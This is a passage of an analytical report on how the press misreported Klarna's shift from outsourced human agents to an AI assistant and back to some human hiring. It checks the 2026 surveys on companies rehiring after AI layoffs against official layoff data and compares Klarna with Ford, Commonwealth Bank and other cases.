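| 9 November 2026 | Fortune | Relying on automation |

Bloomberg's versions describe the mistake as cutting costs too far, with AI making the cuts possible. The AP described the chatbot itself as the mistake and cost as the reason for using it. Fortune left cost out. Each change is small, and a reporter summarizing the story in one sentence might make it without noticing, but a reader of Fortune would conclude that the technology had failed. In the remarks Bloomberg quoted, Siemiatkowski talked about cost and the quality of human support.

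Forkast put "went too far" in quotation marks and attributed the words to Siemiatkowski, although they do not appear among his quoted remarks in the Bloomberg interview.

The Reuters interview is a better source for what the AP wrote. "We probably over indexed a little bit on that," Siemiatkowski said, adding that Klarna had been trying to correct its course for six months. Reuters understood "that" to mean using AI to cut costs at the expense of service and product improvement. This is still a reporter's interpretation, and "a little bit" makes the admission mild, but here it is at least in his own words. The timing also fits, because six months before the interview, in March 2025, Klarna was already advertising for better-paid human agents and had not yet spoken to Bloomberg. Neither the AP nor Fortune cites Reuters.

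### How a 2025 story stayed current

IBTimes UK has published the story at least three times, each time with the word "now" in the headline. *Klarna Slashed 40% of its Staff for AI* (2025) continued with "Now They're Scrambling to Rehire Humans After Customer Backlash". *AI Layoffs Backfire* (Puri, 2026), published on 16 July 2026, said in its headline that companies were "now paying more" to rehire workers they had fired, and in its subheading that Klarna "recruits human support staff amid quality concerns". The third was the article of 1 November. Someone who saw only the last two could think that Klarna had reversed course in the summer of 2026 and was still hurrying to find staff in the autumn.

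In *Klarna News*, published a week before Puri's article, Basher (2026) called the reversal the real Klarna story "right now". Basher was writing for Fluent Support, which sells customer service software. Basher writes that Klarna is moving engineers and marketers into support "eighteen months" after its 2024 claim about 700 agents. Klarna made that claim in February 2024, so by Basher's count the moves date to August 2025, almost a year before the post was published.

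Other retellings kept the dates but lost different details. Huxiu's *上头AI裁员的老板里，超过一半都后悔了* (2026) ("More than half of the bosses who got carried away with AI layoffs have regretted it"), a Chinese article from September, correctly places the admission a little over a year after the February 2024 launch. It also describes the recruiting as a trial. But the summary at the top, which is what a hurried reader will remember, lists Klarna among companies that hired again after layoffs.

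The surveys probably also did much to make Klarna's policy change look recent, because the articles mentioned it without a date next to SHL's findings, which were new in October 2026. This is an inference from how the articles are structured, since none of the reporters claimed that Klarna had just changed its policy.

Klarna's customer service did make some news in 2026. In February, Siemiatkowski again said on the "20 VC" podcast that the company had focused too much on cost. Customer Experience Dive reported his comment and dated the start of the human hiring to May 2025. In November, Klarna confirmed to Fortune that it needed people for complex cases. A reporter could have used either statement to write about Klarna in the present tense, as a company still running a small trial.

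### Why reporters chose Klarna

Neither the AP nor Fortune explained why it picked Klarna, so any explanation is an inference. The main reason is probably that most companies give reporters very little information. SHL's Lucy Beaumont told the AP that companies do not always broadcast their U-turns, and that some have to admit a mistake "quietly, with their tail between their legs". Their shareholders may have liked the original cuts. There is also no reliable national count of workers who lost their jobs to chatbots and later got them back, because companies usually make AI-related layoffs as part of a broader restructuring (The Washington Times, 2026).

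Survey respondents are anonymous, and a journalist who wants a named company to go with the percentages has few to choose from. Klarna is unusually easy to use. In February 2024 it made a precise public claim, about 700 agents, that fits in a headline. In May 2025 its chief executive conceded a mistake on the record, which gives the story a simple before and after. Many readers also know the brand from online checkouts, and more will have heard of it since its New York listing in September 2025.

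Siemiatkowski has also kept the story going by talking about it. After speaking to Bloomberg, he discussed it with Big Technology, an audience at SXSW London, Reuters and "20 VC". In June 2026 he appeared on a Semafor podcast, *Klarna's Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Agentic Commerce, Credit Cards, & Financing Everything* (2026). In the description, Semafor promised "the truth about his AI customer service experiment".

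Once several outlets had used Klarna as an example, others could copy it without looking for a new one. Forkast grouped Klarna with Ford and the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which dropped a plan to cut 45 call-centre jobs. Huxiu grouped Klarna with Meta and the same bank.

Syndio, a much less famous company that makes pay software, comes closer to what SHL means by rebounding. According to Huxiu, Syndio laid off staff in May 2026 to become leaner for the AI era, including Jonathan Vidales, a labour economist who had worked there for five years. Some employees Syndio had wanted to keep then resigned. In August it reopened positions and rehired Vidales, who had applied. Its chief executive, Maria Colacurcio, wrote publicly about the mistake. Here the same person did return to the same employer, although SHL's definition requires the employer to ask. Bussewitz's article, published two months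 later, does not mention Syndio.

Klarna's appearance in these articles is weak evidence of how often companies reverse AI cuts or what a typical reversal looks like. Reporters can only name companies that discuss these decisions publicly, and Klarna does so far more than most.

### Did Klarna fire 700 agents?

The 700 figure was a count of agent equivalents, and contractors employed the people who had done that work. Confusion about this began almost immediately after the 2024 announcement. Siemiatkowski recalled on "20 VC" that people had angrily accused Klarna of "laying people off because of AI".

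Chum repeats the error alongside facts that contradict it. Its Polish headline refers to 700 dismissed employees, but the article describes a fall in external agents from about 3,000 to 2,300. The 2,300 itself looks like 700 subtracted from 3,000, since Siemiatkowski had said "a little more than 2,000". The text attached to the main image adds that Klarna swapped 700 dismissals for "100 experts", a number Klarna has not published.

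Siemiatkowski's version goes too far in the other direction. In 2024 he said only that he knew of no job losses, but by February 2026 he was saying that "nobody lost their job", because the contractors had moved the agents to other clients. That is plausible for large contractors, but Klarna has published nothing to confirm it.

IBTimes UK claimed in 2025 that Klarna had "slashed 40%" of its staff for AI. The claim concerns the company's own employees, whose number fell by 38% between the end of 2022 and the end of 2024, but 56% of that reduction came before the AI assistant went live worldwide. Customer Experience Dive credited AI with the whole fall from 7,000 to 3,000 employees, which includes the layoffs of May 2022.

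### Did it ask the same people back?

There is no public evidence that Klarna brought back former agents. The idea appeared within about two weeks of the Bloomberg interview, in the headline of The Independent's *Klarna's AI replaced 700 workers* (2025), which continued, "It now wants some of them back". The article itself describes the pilot correctly and mentions no plan to bring back former agents. The Independent later corrected the article's timeline but kept the headline.

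Edgecliffe-Johnson wrote in June 2025 that Siemiatkowski was "rehiring" some human agents. The word is natural for a company that is hiring humans again, but it suggests that the same people were returning. Futurism made that claim explicitly, writing that Klarna had started "scrambling to hire back" the full-time workers and contractors it had "axed". This was wrong in several ways, since Klarna said it had laid nobody off because of the assistant, had started with two agents and was looking for different people.

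A few former agents may have returned anyway. The March 2025 advertisement welcomed people with customer service experience, and a Swedish speaker who had answered Klarna's customers for a contractor could have applied. That would not be AI rebounding as SHL defines it, because Klarna would not have asked that person to come back.

### Did it abandon AI?

This claim fits the record least. Siemiatkowski denied it to Big Technology within days of the Bloomberg interview, and Klarna's figure for its AI assistant's work was higher in November 2025 than at launch.

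Basher's headline, "AI Just Got Demoted", is therefore misleading. The post also says that gig workers now answer enquiries "a bot used to handle", but Klarna said the new agents would take difficult conversations from the contractors, not from the assistant.

Klarna's overall hiring picked up slightly. Reuters reported in September 2025 that the company was "back to hiring people" and had more than two dozen open positions. But Siemiatkowski had said in June that Klarna was losing 10 to 15 people a week, so filling two dozen openings would replace about two weeks of departures.

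### What the press got right

The central facts in the AP article are correct. Siemiatkowski conceded a mistake more than once, and Klarna started recruiting human agents in 2025. The AP's use of "again" is also fair, because Klarna had employed customer service staff in Ohio until the end of 2023.

Klarna also invited this kind of coverage. Siemiatkowski had told Bloomberg that "AI can already do all of the jobs that we, as humans, do", a quote Fortune (2025) repeated when it reported the change of direction. After that claim, hiring even two human agents is a legitimate story. The company had also promoted the number 700 for more than a year with little effort to explain that it measured an amount of work, so it can't reasonably complain that people took it for a number of workers.

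Siemiatkowski has since claimed that customer satisfaction with the agents Klarna hires directly is "through the roof". He gave no score, and these agents may handle different cases from everyone else. But if he is right, this supports Bussewitz's point that employers can underestimate what people add to a job.

The AP could have fixed its two sentences by adding a few words to say that cost-cutting in customer service had gone too far, as Bloomberg's revised article did, and that Klarna had begun with a pilot of two new agents.

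## What the rehiring surveys measure, and how Klarna compares with other companies

The most repeated number in the autumn 2026 articles on rehiring came from SHL's survey, in which 19.1% of American workers said that AI had replaced them and that their employer had then asked them back. That would be about 30 million people, but American employers had blamed AI for only about 121,000 announced job cuts so far that year. Other surveys of rehiring measure different things, and most of them would not include Klarna.

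### Nearly one in five Americans

SHL hired the research firm Propeller Insights to survey 2,036 employed adults online in June and July 2026, 1,029 in the United States and 1,007 in the United Kingdom, according to SmarterArticles. The figure was 13% in the United Kingdom and 16% in the two countries combined. Among workers aged 18 to 24, it was 24%.

These percentages are shares of everyone who took the survey. In the United States, 19.1% of 1,029 respondents is about 197 people, and in Britain 13% of 1,007 is about 131. The total, about 328, is 16% of the whole sample, which matches the combined figure. Fortune gets this right in its text, but its headline says that "Nearly 20% of U.S. workers replaced by AI" are being asked back. Most readers will take that as a share of the replaced workers, which would be true only if nearly every American in the survey had lost a job to AI. Neither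 Fortune nor SmarterArticles says how many respondents AI had replaced in total, so the survey figures they report don't show how often replaced workers are asked back.

Respondents also gave their conditions for going back. Just over half (51%) required a substantial pay rise, 42% required written guarantees of job security, and 40% required openness about how the employer would use AI in the role. Among the Americans, 30% wanted an apology or acknowledgement from the company's leaders. Only 8% of the combined group would not go back under any circumstances. Klarna's freelance role would not satisfy many of these people, because its advertisements offer no guaranteed hours.

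SHL sells tests that employers use to assess their staff. Tilo (2026) reports in *AI rebounding will cost more* that SHL's senior vice president, Lucy Beaumont, blames AI rebounding on companies that automate a role before properly assessing "the human capability inside it". SHL's products are meant to prevent that mistake. This commercial interest is a good reason to check the survey's result against other data, though it doesn't make the survey wrong.

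### Why 30 million is too many

SHRM (2026), an American association for human resources managers, equates 5.1% of US wage and salary employment with about 7.9 million jobs. That implies about 155 million jobs in all, 19.1% of which is 29.6 million. Sampling error doesn't make the figure plausible, because CNBC gave a margin of error of 5%, and even 14.1% would be 22 million people.

Official layoff data make this very hard to believe. Gallup cites the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which counted 1.9 million layoffs and discharges, for all reasons, in March 2026. At that rate, American employers would take almost 16 months to let 30 million people go, and there would have been about 82 million layoffs and discharges between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and SHL's survey. More than a third of those would have to be cases where AI replaced the worker and the employer later changed its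 mind.

Visier found that about 5.3% of laid-off employees return to their former employer, which also suggests that the figure of 30 million invitations is too high. Applied to 82 million layoffs, that rate gives about 4 million returns, counting layoffs for any reason. Not everyone who is invited back returns, but if only 8% of people would refuse outright, 30 million invitations should have produced many more than 4 million returns.

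Much of the gap probably comes from how people understood "replaced". SmarterArticles describes the question as covering people who were "laid off or replaced by AI". An employee might answer yes without having left the company, if a manager gave one of their tasks to a chatbot and later gave it back. A freelancer who lost a client for a few months might also answer yes. Even people who did lose a job can report only the reason their employer gave or the one they suspect.

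Careless answers could add to the total, because even a small error rate matters a lot when the real experience is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of workers had really been through this and 5% of the rest ticked yes by mistake. The survey result would be about 6%, six times the true figure. Reaching 19% would take far more mistakes, so carelessness is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

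### What the count of AI job cuts leaves out

The figure of 121,401 job cuts comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs and tracks the cuts that US-based employers announce. Fortune says the figure covers the year through October 2026 and compares it with 54,836 for all of 2025.

The total of 121,401 more likely runs to the end of September than through October. Fortune links it to a CNBC article of 30 October, but Challenger's October figures came out the following week, when Bramwell (2026) covered them in *U.S. Companies Announce Fewest October Job Cuts in Three Years*. On 29 October, Tilo had already given a total of more than 120,000, citing Challenger's September report. If 121,401 includes October, employers blamed AI for at most about 1,400 of that month's 43,994 announced cuts.

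The figure is also out of date. Employers attributed nearly 21,000 job cuts to AI in November, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). That brings the year's total to at least 142,000.

Any count of announcements misses most layoffs. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) gives 692,510 announced cuts for all reasons in the first 11 months of 2026, or about 63,000 a month. The official layoff count for March was 30 times that. Small companies rarely announce layoffs, and large companies that do may not mention AI. Companies also don't usually announce attrition or a decision to buy fewer hours from a contractor. Klarna used both, so a Challenger-style count would have missed most of AI's effect on its workforce.

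Some of the errors are in the opposite direction. A company can take years to carry out a plan, or may drop it. Blumenfeld mentions Procter & Gamble's plan to reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Employers can also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) says in its headline that labour data do not support the attribution. Some of the cuts don't involve replacement. Bussewitz notes that companies also cut jobs to free up money for AI.

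If we make the generous assumption that Challenger misses AI layoffs at the same rate as all layoffs, multiplying its AI totals for 2025 (54,836) and 2026 (about 142,000) by 30 gives about 5.9 million people. That is roughly a fifth of the 30 million implied by SHL's survey, and it includes everyone AI replaced, whether or not their employer wanted them back. If employers asked back three in ten, that would be about 1% of American workers. This is a very rough estimate, but it fits the official data much better than the survey's 19.1%. The survey is decent evidence that some workers were replaced by AI and then asked back, but it doesn't reliably show how many.

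### What employers report

Surveys of employers avoid some of these problems, because managers should know which jobs they cut and why. The press cites Robert Half's July 2026 survey most often. Fortune reports its finding that 32% of US hiring managers whose organisations had cut jobs because of AI later had to reinstate the same or similar roles. The survey appears to be part of the research described in Robert Half's *Two-thirds of U.S. employers plan to increase hiring* (2026), which covered more than 2,000 hiring managers.

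Kelly Services (2026), another staffing firm, instead presents the 32% as a share of all US hiring managers. If three in ten organisations had cut posts because of AI, Fortune's version would mean that about 10% of all managers had seen a reversal, compared with 32% in Kelly's version. Kelly's version would also require at least 32% of all organisations to have made such cuts.

The managers who had reinstated roles could give more than one reason:

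| Reason for reinstating the role | Share of managers |
| --- | --- |
| It needed institutional knowledge or context that AI could not replace | 40% |
| It involved managing relationships | 39% |
| Business demand had increased | 39% |
| It needed more human oversight and quality control than expected | 38% |

Higher demand differs from the other three reasons because a role reinstated to meet it is not evidence that AI failed. A company that cuts ten posts may need some of them again if its sales double, even if its AI works as expected. Klarna has also been growing, but its stated reason for recruiting people, to handle complex and sensitive cases, is closer to the first two reasons. Brooks Holtom, a management professor at Georgetown University, told Bussewitz that customer service chatbots often have to refer a complaint to someone who can judge how serious it is.

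The 32% is a share of organisations, not workers. A company that cut 100 posts and reinstated one counts as much as a company that reinstated all 100. Robert Half earns money when employers hire, so it has a financial interest in the finding, much as SHL does.

Tilo cites a survey in which Careerminds, an outplacement company, did ask about the number of roles. Of the organisations that had made AI-led layoffs, 32.7% had already rehired for between a quarter and half of the roles they cut, and 35.6% had rehired for more than half. Together, 68% had rehired for at least a quarter of the roles, more than twice Robert Half's figure as Fortune interpreted it. The two firms probably surveyed different kinds of employers, but such a wide gap suggests that neither figure is a reliable guide to employers in general.

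Regret is more common than rehiring in some of these surveys, and reports sometimes merge the two. The software company Orgvue, quoted by Kelly Services, found that 39% of business leaders had made employees redundant because of AI and that 55% of those leaders said they had made wrong decisions about the redundancies. That is 21% of all the leaders, but an employer can regret a layoff without hiring anyone. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) says that in some studies roughly a third of companies had either rehired some workers or expressed regret.

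### Gartner's forecast

In October 2026 Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2029 employers will rehire 30% of the employees they terminated and replaced with AI, often at a higher cost. The press release's headline adds a condition, "if Organisations Don't Overhaul Workforce Planning", so Gartner could attribute a much lower rehiring rate to better planning.

Gartner doesn't explain in the release where the 30% comes from. It cites a survey of 297 heads of human resources, which found that 19% of organisations had effective workforce planning, but that figure doesn't directly measure rehiring. SmarterArticles reports that Gartner analyst Tori Paulman told Computerworld that 30% is an average across organisations of all sizes and that the figure for large enterprises is closer to 40%. Gartner sells advice on workforce planning and uses the release to promote its planning framework and a conference.

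If Gartner means that the same people will return, the forecast is bold, at almost six times Visier's 5.3%. AI layoffs may be easier to reverse than most, though, because the work often still exists. Applied to the roughly 142,000 cuts that employers blamed on AI in 2026, the forecast would mean about 43,000 people returning.

Klarna would not count in most of these figures:

| Source | What the figure counts | Figure | Would Klarna count? |
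| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SHL | Workers who say AI replaced them and their employer asked them back | 16% | No, it is not known to have asked anyone back |
| Robert Half | Organisations that cut posts for AI and reinstated the same or similar ones | 32% | Perhaps, if outsourced work counts as posts |
| Careerminds | Organisations that refilled at least a quarter of the roles they cut in AI-led layoffs | 68% | No, by its own account it made no such layoffs |
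| Orgvue | Leaders who regret decisions about AI redundancies | 55% | No, for the same reason |
| Gartner | Replaced employees whom employers will rehire by 2029 (forecast) | 30% | No, it did not employ the agents |

Orgvue's is the closest call. Siemiatkowski has admitted a mistake more than once, but he was talking about cost and quality, not redundancies.

### Klarna, Ford and Commonwealth Bank

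Ford and the Commonwealth Bank of Australia often appear beside Klarna in articles about rehiring, but the three companies did quite different things.

Ford had relied increasingly on automated systems to check vehicle quality and was disappointed with the results. Charles Poon, a vice president, said Ford had mistakenly believed that it could get a high-quality product just by introducing AI and giving it the design requirements. SmarterArticles' *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (2026) reports that Ford assembled a group of about 350 experienced engineers over three years, through new hires, promotions and the return of former staff. Their job was to catch likely failures before parts went into production.

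Retellings have simplified the Ford case too. Fortune writes that Ford hired and promoted the 350 engineers in June 2026, but that is when Ford announced it. *The Work AI Handed Back* (Illingworth, 2026) opens by saying that Ford let its veteran engineers go and then put 350 of them back on quality, but later says that only some of the 350 were former employees. The engineers Ford promoted had never left, and some of the former employees may have retired or resigned before AI affected their jobs. Without a breakdown of the 350, we can't tell how many Ford had replaced with AI and then asked back.

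Commonwealth Bank had planned to cut 45 call-centre jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. It reversed the layoffs because the bot increased the number of calls, according to Kelly Services. Kelly doesn't explain how, but customers the bot failed to help may have called again. For example, if the bot helped 300 of 1,000 callers and the other 700 called again, the bank would receive 1,700 calls and its staff would still have 700 problems to solve.

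| | Klarna | Ford | Commonwealth Bank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who was cut | Outsourced agents, whose work Klarna put at 700 agent equivalents | Veteran engineers, according to Illingworth; no number given | 45 call-centre jobs, in a plan the bank withdrew |
| Who returned or joined | A "small number" of new agents, two at the start | About 350 engineers, many of them former employees | The staff whose jobs the bank had planned to cut |
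| Terms | Freelance, from 400 kronor an hour | None reported | The jobs they already had |
| What AI still does | Work equal to 853 agents in November 2025 | Quality control, alongside the engineers | Not stated by Kelly Services |
| Closest meaning of rehiring | New people on new terms | A mixture, including some former employees | The same people, though mostly as a cancelled layoff |

Commonwealth Bank comes closest to rehiring in the narrow sense, because the same people kept the same work. It is also the clearest case of the technology falling short, since the bank planned the layoffs expecting fewer calls and got more. But withdrawing a planned layoff isn't quite AI rebounding, and Syndio's rehiring of Jonathan Vidales is closer to it.

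Ford fits the looser press term, "AI boomerang", better than SHL's term. It brought in experienced people for work it had expected AI to do, some of them former employees. Like Klarna, it kept the AI. A spokesperson told Bussewitz that AI had been "an important part of our quality gains". In June, Ford ranked first among mainstream brands in J.D. Power's study of new-car quality for the first time in 16 years. Illingworth mentions the ranking but can't show how much the engineers contributed to it.

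Klarna fits only the loosest meaning of rehiring. It recruited different people, as freelancers, for the harder work, while its AI assistant kept the easier work. The nearest parallel may be IBM. Kelly Services says IBM replaced some human resources work with AI. The system handled 94% of routine requests but struggled with the other 6%, which included ethical dilemmas, and IBM later announced plans to triple its entry-level hiring in the United States. Kelly doesn't show that the system's difficulties led to the hiring plans, and entry-level recruits would be an odd choice for the hardest requests. Klarna, by contrast, recruited for the kind of work it said its assistant couldn't do well.
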